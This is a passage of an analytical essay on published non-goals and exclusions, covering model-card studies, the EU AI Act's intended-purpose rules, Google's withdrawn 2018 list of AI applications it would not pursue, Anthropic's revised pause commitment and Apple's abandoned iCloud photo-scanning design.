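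The cut-off presumably exists to spare teams from documenting every experiment, but it also leaves out the exclusions a risk reviewer would find most useful. Suppose a department builds a prototype to judge whether asylum applicants are telling the truth, finds that it does badly with people who speak through an interpreter, and abandons it. This would be a non-goal with a good reason behind it, but the public wouldn't see it. A reviewer assessing a similar tool elsewhere couldn't learn about the interpreter problem, and outsiders couldn't tell if the first department revived the project, at least until it reached a pilot.

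The published records therefore come only from projects that somebody judged good enough to try on real cases. A reviewer can't use them to estimate how often departments reject a tool or to learn why. A freedom of information request might produce an internal record, but the requester would first need to suspect that the project existed.

The form's "alternatives considered" field comes closest to documenting non-goals. The fictional council uses it to explain that it decided against keeping its old spreadsheets because the process depended on a single employee. The Public Sector Fraud Authority uses it to describe how assessors do the job by hand, which reads more like an answer to the form's previous question, about the process the tool replaces. If the authority ever considered a tool that flags individual suspects and decided against it, this field would have been the place to record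 that.

### Model cards and the evidence on their use

Researchers proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany an AI model, with sections such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations" (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, *Model Cards Revisited*, 2025). Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, adopted the format. Its template has a heading for out-of-scope use, where developers describe misuse, malicious use and uses for which the model will not work well. A reviewer would want to distinguish these, because a warning about malicious use implies that the model may be good at the task, while a warning about poor performance implies that it is not.

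The largest study of these cards is now mainly of historical interest. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 model repositories that were on Hugging Face in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Fewer than half of the repositories (32,111) had a card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers found each section by keyword and used software to group its sentences by theme. Of the sections on uses that developers had filled in, 58.2% described what the model was for, but only 8.1% mentioned improper or out-of-scope uses.

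Liang and colleagues also found disclaimers in 11.6% of the completed limitations sections. Only 17.4% of cards had such a section, so about 2% of all cards (0.174 × 0.116) contained a disclaimer there. Disclaimers were much more common among popular models. Of the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39 had a limitations section, and 89.2% of those sections (about 35) included a disclaimer.

A more recent study suggests that the field has become common. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%, compared with more than 90% for technical matters such as the model's architecture. If the cards were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. The 60% is not directly comparable with the 8% from Liang and colleagues, who looked for a theme within completed sections across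 tens of thousands of mostly obscure models, while Mamirov and colleagues judged whether each card covered the topic at all.

They graded each topic as detailed, mentioned only or absent. Their 60% figure combines the first two grades, so a card with one vague line counts the same as a careful one. They also found information about usage under 97 different headings, so a developer's statement of what a system is not for may be hard to find, as it was in the fraud authority's record.

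Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ethical guidelines with ten model cards, five that earlier researchers had praised and five for models that were trending in early 2025. Four of the praised cards included some assessment of the risks of using the model, but only two of the cards for trending models did. Ten cards are far too few to generalise from, but the result is a reason not to assume that the habits of the most popular developers in 2022 have lasted.

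### A filled field and an informative one

Liang and colleagues quote two typical disclaimers: that a model is "not intended for production", meaning that nobody should rely on it in a working product, and that it "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool". The second is useful to a reviewer if the model analyzes chest scans, because diagnosis is the obvious next use, but it would add nothing for a model that writes tweets.

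The first disclaimer would fit almost any model. A developer who expects companies to build products on the model can include it just as easily as one who would strongly object. If both kinds of developer include it 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is one, and the reviewer's estimate should not change.

Suppose that the developer of the chest-scan model wrote this instead:

> Do not use this model to diagnose patients. We trained it on scans from two hospitals that use the same make of machine. On scans from a third hospital with different machines, its accuracy fell from 91% to 74%.

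The figures are invented, but a hospital with its own scans could check a claim like this one. The statement may also put off the customers who would pay the developer most, which makes it credible in much the same way as Tor's admissions of weakness. It still describes a limitation, not a non-goal, since the developer would presumably welcome a more accurate model.

Automation makes it easier to fill in a field without making a decision. Of the 639 environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 matched text generated by two tools for building models. This is reasonable for emissions, because the tools can track a model's carbon emissions during training and insert the figure. But no tool can measure which uses the developers decided against, so an automatically generated out-of-scope section could only list misuses to be expected of any model of the same type.

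In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The employee could work out what each model did and how people might misuse it, but could not report a decision that the developers had never written down. Weekly downloads of the 42 models increased moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. This suggests a commercial motive for having a card, whether or not its exclusions mean anything.

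Scoring systems for documentation may not help much. Mamirov and colleagues propose a system in which three language models vote on how complete a developer's documentation is, with 3 points out of 100 for out-of-scope uses. Scoring the documentation for one model costs less than six cents, so it is practical to score thousands. But the score depends only on whether the documentation is specific and substantive, so a fluent list of generic misuses might do as well as an honest account of what the developers refused to build.

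### Legal consequences in the EU

A developer faces few consequences for a careless model card, but under the EU's AI Act, what a company writes about its system's purpose can determine the company's legal duties. The act places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name.

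Under Article 25, a customer who changes that purpose in a way that makes an ordinary system high-risk becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must cooperate by giving the customer the necessary information, technical access and other assistance. However, if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, it has no obligation to hand over the documentation.

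Read literally, the exception cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the original provider's status as provider. Recital 86, part of the act's explanatory preamble, suggests a narrower reading, in which a company that has expressly excluded the change is exempt only from the duty to help.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

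Imagine that a small company sells software that summarises long documents, and a supermarket chain adapts it to read CVs and score applicants from one to ten. Recruitment is on the act's high-risk list, so the chain becomes the provider. It now has to manage the system's risks, document how it works and show that it is accurate enough. To do this, it needs to know how the supplier trained and tested the software. Whether the supplier must tell it depends on what the supplier wrote beforehand:

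| The supplier's statement | Must it help the supermarket? | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Nothing about hiring |
| "Customers must not turn this product into a high-risk system under the AI Act." | No | Almost nothing, since any supplier could write it |
| "Do not use this product to score job applicants. In our tests it left out relevant experience when a CV showed a career break." | Probably not | A specific danger, which the supermarket can test for |

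The third supplier has been the most helpful but has weaker legal protection than the second. If a college adapted the product to mark exams, which is also on the high-risk list, the third supplier might have to help because it had ruled out only hiring, while the second would not have to. Article 25 gives a supplier no extra protection for giving a reason, publishing a test result or building a technical barrier, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the blanket sentence. The supplier could add the specific warning too, but this would bring no further legal protection and might lose it some sales.

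Under the act, a disclaimer doesn't protect a supplier whose own marketing contradicts it. If the supplier advertised its product to recruiters, hiring would be part of the intended purpose despite the disclaimer, and the supplier would be the provider of a high-risk system. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they can't avoid addressing a likely danger by declaring it out of scope. But this duty doesn't apply to a supplier whose product isn't classed as high-risk. Such a supplier could use the blanket disclaimer, keep recruitment out of its advertisements and sell to customers it strongly suspects are screening applicants.

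The exception is still defensible, because a company that never meant its software for hiring shouldn't have to open its technical files to every customer who ignores a clear warning. Without those files, the supermarket may be unable to meet the requirements and buy a product made for recruitment instead. That would be good for applicants, but if nobody checks, the supermarket can go on scoring CVs with software that neither company has tested for the purpose. A reviewer of the supplier would therefore learn more from its sales materials and customer list than from the disclaimer.

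## Google's list of AI applications it would not pursue

On 7 June 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a list of AI applications that the company would not design or deploy. No law required the list, which covered Google's own work as well as its customers'. Google removed it on 4 February 2025.

### The protest over Project Maven

Google supplied image-recognition technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In the spring of 2018, staff who objected sent Pichai an open letter, reprinted by Global News, asking him to cancel the project and to "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" against ever building warfare technology. More than 3,100 employees signed it. Asaro, announcing support from outside academics, cites a Gizmodo report that more than a dozen employees had resigned.

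Google gave the protesters part of what they wanted. It confirmed that it would not renew the Maven contract and published its principles days later, according to *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News. But its ban was narrower than the ban on warfare technology that the staff had asked for.

### The four exclusions and their qualifying words

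Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", Google ruled out four areas:

1. Technologies likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
3. Surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms", whether they collect information or only use it.
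4. Anything built for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or international law, as most countries understand them.

Google added that it would keep working with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The first and fourth items are close to what Ubl calls negated goals. Hardly any company aims to cause overall harm or violate human rights, and under the first item Google itself would weigh the harm. The second and third are real non-goals because they describe work Google could plausibly have sought. Maven had just shown that the Pentagon would pay for similar work.

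In the second item, the word "principal" could exempt technology with several purposes. Read literally, the exclusion doesn't cover a tool that mostly sorts images and occasionally helps someone choose a target. "Directly" also narrows the exclusion, while "implementation" might extend it to a general tool that a customer builds into a weapon.

The third item permits surveillance that respects accepted norms, but Google didn't name a treaty or institution that defines those norms. Governments disagree about how much surveillance they may conduct, and one could argue that a practice most of them share has become accepted. Google didn't give its engineers a test like the IETF's four-part test for wiretapping. Kelleher (2018) noted the vagueness on the day the list appeared, in the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

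### One clear proposal and one arguable one

If an arms manufacturer had asked Google in 2019 for software that picks out people in a camera image and steers an explosive drone into them, the second item on the list would have excluded it, because the product is a weapon whose principal purpose is to injure people. Google would not have needed to weigh benefits against risks or consult an expert on international law.

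Suppose an air force had asked for software that marks vehicles and people in drone video. Analysts would review the marks and sometimes pass a location to officers, who might order a strike. The same software would help rescuers find survivors after a flood.

An engineer who opposed the deal could say that the software helps the air force kill people. A sales manager could reply that its principal purpose is sorting video, that an analyst and an officer would have to act before anyone was injured, and that Google had expressly allowed search and rescue. Whether the surveillance item applied might depend on where the drones flew and whether that country had consented, which Google might not know.

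The principles also listed factors for judging a technology's likely uses, such as how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one. These factors would count against software built specially for the air force and in favour of an ordinary product that the air force bought, but they don't settle the question. The second proposal closely resembles Maven, so the list Google published after the Maven protest did not clearly rule out a similar project.

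### What Google disclosed about its reviews

Vague wording leaves the decision to whoever applies it. *Google AI Principles updates, six months in* says the principles are "intentionally high-level" so that they can adapt to new circumstances, and describes three groups that would apply them. A responsible innovation team made initial assessments, senior experts advised, and a council of executives took the hardest cases. These groups had completed more than 100 reviews. Most projects passed, some changed, and Google held back a few products, including a general-purpose facial recognition service that other companies could have built into their own software.

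Google's most fully documented refusal concerns lending. According to its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, a committee in Google's cloud business decided in 2019 against a product for judging creditworthiness, because a system built with the data then available could treat people differently by race or gender. The committee reaffirmed the decision in mid-2020. A second committee turned down many custom projects of the same kind, and the business then paused all such work until it could reduce the risks.

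*Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters article published by Euronews, had reported part of this story from interviews. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, but a committee voted unanimously in October 2020 to reject a financial firm's proposal. The committee told the sales team that the business hoped to develop credit products someday, once research on unfair bias had caught up.

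The credit policy was a better non-goal than anything on the public list because it named a specific product, gave a reason, had a committee to enforce it and included a condition for revisiting it. But it was based on avoiding unfair bias, one of the principles' general objectives, rather than on any of the four exclusions. The same Reuters report describes Google holding back new services that read emotions from faces, partly because expressions mean different things in different cultures. These accounts show that the review process could stop profitable work, but not that the weapons exclusion ever did.

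Outsiders saw only the cases Google chose to discuss. They could not read the proposals or the arguments, and it was unclear who sat on the committees. Reuters described about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers reviewing potential deals, while Google's report from the same year describes a deal committee of four senior executives, all of whom had to agree. Critics told Reuters that such committees couldn't be truly independent and that competition limited what they would disclose. Google dissolved a planned external advisory group in April 2019, little more than a week after announcing it, when staff objected to one of its members.

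Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews that year, over twice as many as before. The count shows that the process was active, but not how strictly Google applied it. In the same report, Google warned beside the four exclusions that "this list may evolve" as the company gained experience, but did not specify what experience would justify revisiting the list.

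The list gave outsiders something to hold Google to. In a letter published by the American Civil Liberties Union, a coalition quoted the surveillance exclusion and urged Google to commit fully to not releasing a facial recognition product that governments could use. Google later released a restricted service for recognising celebrities, which its executive council had approved.

### The removal in February 2025

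Google replaced the 2018 principles with three broad ones, on innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Comparing the old exclusions with Google's *Our AI Principles* shows what it dropped:

| 2018 exclusion | Closest wording in the revised principles |
|---|---|
| Overall harm | Develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| Weapons | None |
| Surveillance that violates accepted norms | None |
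| Purposes contrary to international law and human rights | Use human oversight and feedback to align AI with widely accepted principles of both |

The two items that had come closest to negated goals survived in some form. The two real non-goals disappeared.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that many organisations build on, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also pointed to a global competition for AI leadership, which they thought democracies should win. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security", among other aims.

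Hassabis and Manyika's first argument supports changing the rule more than dropping it. A company that sells a general model to millions of customers can't foresee every use, so a promise about all uses may be unrealistic. But the company could still refuse to design a weapon itself or to adapt a model for one. Hassabis and Manyika kept part of this distinction, writing that Google would consider whether a project needed custom development or relied on widely available technology. They didn't explain why the exclusion of weapons had to be removed.

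Nor did they mention that Google had removed a list. In a banner added to the 2018 post, Google mentioned "updates" to the principles but did not describe them. *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* (Zeff, 2025) credits Bloomberg with spotting the change first. Bloomberg's report, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025), relied on screenshots of the old page. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found a copy in the Internet Archive showing that the list was still online on 30 January. A Google spokesperson declined to answer their specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

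The revision drew immediate criticism. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the US privacy organisation EPIC accused Google of breaking a promise and replacing it with vague language. An AFP report in Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), noted that the revision came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish why Google acted. A year later, Google (2026) said only that the update reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI.

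### Google's military work since then

Contract documents confirm that Google signed a deal with the Department of Defense in July 2025. Biddle (2026) obtained the documents through a freedom of information lawsuit and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each received a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from "warfighting" and intelligence to logistics. Many of the documents are heavily redacted, so it is hard to tell which of these purposes Google worked on.

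The Pentagon then announced on 1 May 2026 that Google was among the companies that had agreed to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that some companies had active contracts and others had yet to sign formal ones (*Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, 2026). Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini models were already on GenAI.mil, the department's main AI portal, when rival systems joined them in August. More than 1.3 million defence personnel had used the portal by May, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026).

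The terms of the classified deal rest on weaker evidence. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarises an April 2026 report in The Information, which cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter. By this account:

- The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The contract states that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.
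- Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions about operations.
- Google will help to adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said that the "not intended for" wording has no legal force, so the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily mean that a person must step in between the choice of a target and the order to fire. Both lawyers were interpreting clauses that remain unconfirmed. The government had not yet handed over Google's classified contract when Biddle wrote in September 2026.

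Google has confirmed only part of this. A spokesperson called the deal an extension of an agreement from the previous November and said Google remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

None of this reporting shows that Google has designed a weapon. Supplying a general model to a classified network might even have been compatible with the 2018 list, on the sales manager's reading of "principal purpose". The July 2025 contract is harder to reconcile with the list, because Google agreed to build tools for a military customer for stated purposes that included warfighting. Google now offers something closer to a use restriction than a non-goal, because it concerns how the Pentagon should use the models and no longer what Google will make.

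More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against classified work, and Google signed the contract the same day. The employees argued that Google's own representatives can't know what the customer is doing on a classified network. This is a serious objection to the new wording, because a use restriction depends on someone being able to see how the technology is used. Departures continued. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported in June that a Google director had left over the contracts. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), which relies partly on the BBC, reported in October that two researchers had left.

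### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a different kind of limit in 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 included a conditional commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the safeguards the policy required. A 2024 version already let Anthropic lower those safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without comparable protection. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

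Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He argued that promising to stop alone made little sense while competitors kept advancing quickly, and that stopping wouldn't help anyone. On this view, careless developers would set the pace if careful ones paused. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told TIME that he understood the decision but took it as a sign that society was unprepared for the risks. He also worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could build up gradually without any single moment that raised the alarm.

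Anthropic's argument is more specific than Google's, but it makes the commitment very hard to test. An outsider would have to measure both the danger of the company's model and its lead over its rivals. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so the promise would lapse when the pressure to cut corners was greatest.

Both companies were using a version of the argument from the IETF's debate that somebody else will build the technology anyway. This argument has some force when holding back would change nothing. But Google knew in 2018 that other companies could take over its work on Maven when it promised to think long term "even if it means making short-term tradeoffs". Competition can justify dropping almost any limit that costs money, so a company that cites it ought to explain what has changed since it made the promise. Each company that drops a limit also adds to the competition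 that the others cite.

A company can keep its limits despite competition. In the same month, Anthropic lost a Pentagon deal because it demanded contractual guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic's willingness to accept these consequences is better evidence of its commitment to those two limits than any published principle.

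### The disputed promise not to advance the frontier

Anthropic's supposed commitment not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities may never have existed either. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and had held back the first version of Claude in 2022. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024 and claimed better results than OpenAI's GPT-4, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI risk, argued over whether it had broken its word. Some people, including the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, recalled Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying in private that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Others had understood only a general preference for caution. Anthropic had never published such a commitment, so people had to rely on memory and had no agreed meaning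 of "frontier". They could not compare two versions of a page, as Google's critics had done.

### The value of a list that its author can withdraw

Google's list may seem to have been of little value, because the company wrote it, interpreted it in private and deleted it when circumstances changed. A reviewer who relied on it in 2018 to rule out military work over the following decade would have been wrong. Even while the list was in force, outsiders had little chance of detecting a breach, because the projects most likely to breach it would have been confidential.

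Another interpretation is that the list was valuable because it created a public record. Civil liberties groups could quote it in their campaign over facial recognition, and journalists could show within a day exactly what Google had removed. If Google had kept its weapons policy private, it could have changed course without anyone outside the company noticing until the contracts appeared. The criticism might then have resembled the argument over Claude 3.

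The first reading seems right about prediction and the second about accountability. A list like Google's should barely lower a reviewer's estimate of how likely the company is to do military work in the long term. The list is still worth having because it obliges the company to change its policy in public. But Google announced its new principles on the day it adopted them, too late for critics to influence the decision. A promise of 60 days' notice, like the one in Retort's statement, would have left Google free to drop the list while giving its staff and the public time to object.

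## Apple's promise not to extend its photo-scanning system

Unlike Google, whose committees applied its exclusions in private, Apple tried to build some of its limits into software that outsiders could inspect. On 5 August 2021 (New America, *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes*, 2021), Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. When critics warned that governments would want other pictures on the list, Apple promised to refuse such requests. It cancelled the system in December 2022 without releasing it.

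### How the system would have worked

Many companies search customers' files for child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, on their own servers. Apple planned to start the search on the customer's phone:

1. A neural network called NeuralHash turns each photo into a short code, or hash. A resized or cropped copy of a picture should get the same code as the original.
2. The phone compares the code with an encrypted list of codes for known abuse images. The encryption keeps the phone from learning whether the photo matches.
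3. The phone uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", an encrypted record that contains the result and a low-resolution copy.
4. Once an account passes a threshold number of matches, Apple's servers can open the vouchers for the matching photos, but no others. A second hash function then checks the copies.
5. An Apple employee looks at the copies. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports the user to a child-safety organisation, which in the US is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

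The encryption itself enforced the threshold. *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, a review by the cryptographer Pinkas that Apple published, describes two layers of encryption in each voucher. Apple could remove the outer layer only if the photo matched, which would reveal one share of the key to the inner layer. Apple would need enough shares to work out that key, much as it takes two points to fix a straight line. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count an account's matches before the account passed the threshold.

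### What "one in a trillion" measured

Apple published a longer account of the safeguards on 13 August in response to fears of government surveillance, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). In that document, Apple (2021) said it expected to set the threshold at 30 matches and that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion. In Apple's tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches on 100 million photos that were not abuse images, and none on a separate set of about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. For safety, Apple assumed an error rate of one in a million, about 33 times the rate in its main test, and a photo library larger than any customer's.

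The threshold of 30 matches was much higher than the one-in-a-trillion target required. Suppose that errors occur three times in 100 million photos, and that the largest library holds a million photos. That library would contain 0.03 false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least *k* of them is roughly 0.03ᵏ ÷ *k*!, which for seven matches is about four in a quadrillion, far below one in a trillion. Apple said it might change the threshold after further testing, as long as it still met the target, so it could have lowered the threshold considerably without breaking its promise.

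Apple's figure estimates how often accidental errors would flag an account, regardless of which pictures are on the list. If a government managed to add 5,000 photos of a banned demonstration, and a student had saved 30 of them from news sites, NeuralHash would find 30 matches. All of them would be correct, because the photos would be on the list, and the false-alarm rate would still be below one in a trillion, so the figure is no reason for a reviewer to stop worrying about a changed list.

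### The promise and the measures behind it

Apple stated the non-goal most clearly in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). It wrote that the technology was "limited to detecting CSAM stored in iCloud" and that "we will not accede to any government's request to expand it". In the longer document, it also promised to refuse any request to add other images to the list or to have its reviewers report anything else. It gave no conditions for revisiting either promise.

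Extending the system was a real non-goal, because a wider search was plausible. In their critique *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and 12 other security researchers point out that the EU already wanted scanning on people's devices to cover terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse.

Apple offered several measures in support of its promise:

- A code would go on the list only if child-safety organisations under at least two different governments had each submitted it.
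- Apple would ship the list inside the operating system, in the same version worldwide, so that nobody could send a special list to one person's phone.
- Apple would publish a fingerprint of each list, which users could compare with the one on their phone. Auditors could confirm that Apple had used only codes that the organisations had in common.
- An employee would check every flagged account before Apple reported anyone.
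- The phone would check only photos bound for iCloud, so a user who turned off iCloud Photos would also turn off the scanning.

These measures are far more specific than anything Google published about its list, and outsiders could have checked several of them. But an auditor could confirm only where the codes came from, not what the pictures showed. In the US, NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation that may legally hold the images, so Apple couldn't inspect them either. Apple openly assumed that an organisation might include other pictures by mistake or under coercion, and relied on the two-government rule and its human reviewers to catch them.

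### The critics' argument

Critics based their objection on how the matching works. NeuralHash compares codes and, as Apple itself stressed, contains no information about abuse images. If someone added the code for a picture of a dissident to the list, NeuralHash would find that picture just as readily. A government that wanted to search for other still images would need only a new list. Searching text or video would require new software, which Apple could deliver in an ordinary update.

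According to Abelson and colleagues, the EU, the UK and Australia already had laws that let them order companies to change what a scanner looks for, and many other countries have weaker legal limits on government. The public wouldn't notice a new entry on the scanner's list because the underlying images are secret. Someone could even alter a real abuse image until it had the same code as, say, a photo of a political rival, and both organisations might then submit that code in good faith.

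The remaining safeguards are Apple's own rules. The two-government rule works only while Apple is able and willing to enforce it, and governments can cooperate to get around it. Abelson and colleagues asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. A government that could push Apple to accept new entries could also push it to lower the threshold. The researchers doubted that Apple would always resist. It had moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed a voting app associated with the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian app store.

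The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also feared that governments would use the system for mass surveillance. In *Apple Adds a Backdoor to iMessage and iCloud Storage*, Schneier (2021) collected other reactions, including an open letter to Apple and a news report of dissent among its staff.

### Apple's replies

Apple answered that it had refused government demands to weaken its customers' privacy before and would continue to refuse them. It also argued that nobody could get innocent people reported just by tampering with the list. In the student's case, an Apple employee would open the low-resolution copies, see that they showed a demonstration, and report nothing. To get the student reported, whoever had tampered with the list would also have to tell Apple's reviewers which pictures to flag and force them to do it.

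This is a good answer to a secret attack from outside, but a much weaker one to a legal order addressed to Apple, since Apple controls the reviewers, the threshold and the two-government rule.

Apple also compared its design with the usual method, in which a company scans every photo on its servers. Under Apple's design, the company would learn only about matching photos, and only in accounts that had passed the threshold. Abelson and colleagues reply that a server can search only what people upload, whereas a scanner on the phone would need just a small change to search files that never leave it. Both points seem right. Apple's design would have revealed less about its customers at launch, but it would have been easier to extend to other files on the phone.

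### Promising not to extend a system and preventing it

A design can stop some people from extending a system while leaving others free to do so. Apple's encryption would have prevented a curious employee from opening the vouchers of an account with only a few matches. The single worldwide list would have made it hard for a police force to single out one suspect. But Apple wrote the software and could replace it, so none of these measures could bind Apple itself:

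| Limit | What enforced it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Only abuse images on the list | Agreement between organisations under two governments | Two cooperating governments, or a change in Apple's rule |
| No access below 30 matches | Encryption | A software update with a lower threshold |
| Only photos bound for iCloud | Apple's software | A software update |
| Reports of abuse images only | Apple's reviewers | New instructions to staff |

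The surest way to keep a scanner from being extended is not to build one, much as the IETF refused to design for wiretapping. Apple could still add a scanner to its phones in any update, but a government that wanted one would have to make Apple write, test and release a new system, which would take time and be hard to hide. If every phone already had a scanner, the government might only have to order Apple to add a few thousand codes to an encrypted file. A reviewer assessing any promise not to extend a system should therefore work out the smallest change that would break it and whether anyone outside would notice.

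### The pause and the cancellation

Apple never had to show whether it would keep its promise. In September 2021, it postponed the launch to collect more comments. By then, researchers had extracted an early version of NeuralHash from existing iPhone software. Within 48 hours of that version's publication, people had made innocent pictures that shared a code with another image. Protesters could have used such pictures to flood Apple with false matches, though Apple's second hash function was meant to catch them.

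In December 2022, Apple dropped the plan and announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos, which means Apple doesn't hold the keys to read them. It explained its reasons more fully in August 2023, in a letter to the child-safety group Heat Initiative that WIRED published. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for data thieves. He also warned that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands to search encrypted messages. In 2021, Apple had told its critics that it designed the system to prevent that kind of expansion.

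Apple focused instead on Communication Safety, a feature that blurs nude images and warns children who are about to send or view them. It may protect some children from new abuse. But it doesn't compare pictures with a list of known abuse images or report anyone to the authorities, so it does nothing about the abuse images adults keep in iCloud.

### The abuse that Apple did not detect

Maruf (2026) reports in *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years* that West Virginia's attorney general sued Apple on 19 February 2026 for allowing abuse images on iCloud. According to the lawsuit, Apple made 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023 and Google made 1.47 million. The two companies offer different services, and these numbers count what they detected and reported, not what their customers stored. Still, Google made about 5,500 times as many reports, and offenders probably don't avoid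 Apple to that extent. Apple would probably have found a good deal of abuse material if it had looked.

It is less clear how much the 2021 system would have found. Apple built it to recognise known still images, but Abelson and colleagues note that most abuse material had been video for some years. Offenders could also have turned off iCloud Photos or altered their pictures. In an experiment the researchers cite, nearly imperceptible changes hid 99.9% of images from this kind of matching. West Virginia itself alleges that NeuralHash is far inferior to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that other companies use. But Google's numbers suggest that many offenders take few precautions, so even a flawed scanner would probably have found some abuse material.

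Two people who use the pseudonyms Amy and Jessica sued Apple in 2024 because images of their abuse as children were still circulating on iCloud. They sought to represent 2,680 people and put damages as high as $32.8 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*. They argued that the lack of any detection was a product defect.

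Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 13 July 2026 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that broadly shields online services from liability for their users' content. She observed that no law forbids or requires companies to scan for abuse images, and called on lawmakers to act, writing that the victims "deserve better." Their lawyer said they were considering an appeal.

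In *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, law professor Goldman (2026) criticises the judge for treating encryption almost as an afterthought. Goldman argues that forced scanning of private files would create a dangerous opening for criminals and for governments that want to control people's behaviour. Goldman also thinks Apple brought some of the pressure on itself by showing that it was willing to scan. Once a company has published a detailed design, it can no longer easily claim that the system is impossible to build, even if it later abandons the design.

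West Virginia is seeking an order that would make Apple deploy effective detection. Apple responds that compelled searches would conflict with federal law and the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable government searches, according to Legal Newsline's *Apple wants W.Va. child sex abuse case in federal court*. A federal court has since returned the case to state court, and Apple has given notice that it will appeal, according to Legal Newsline's *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*.

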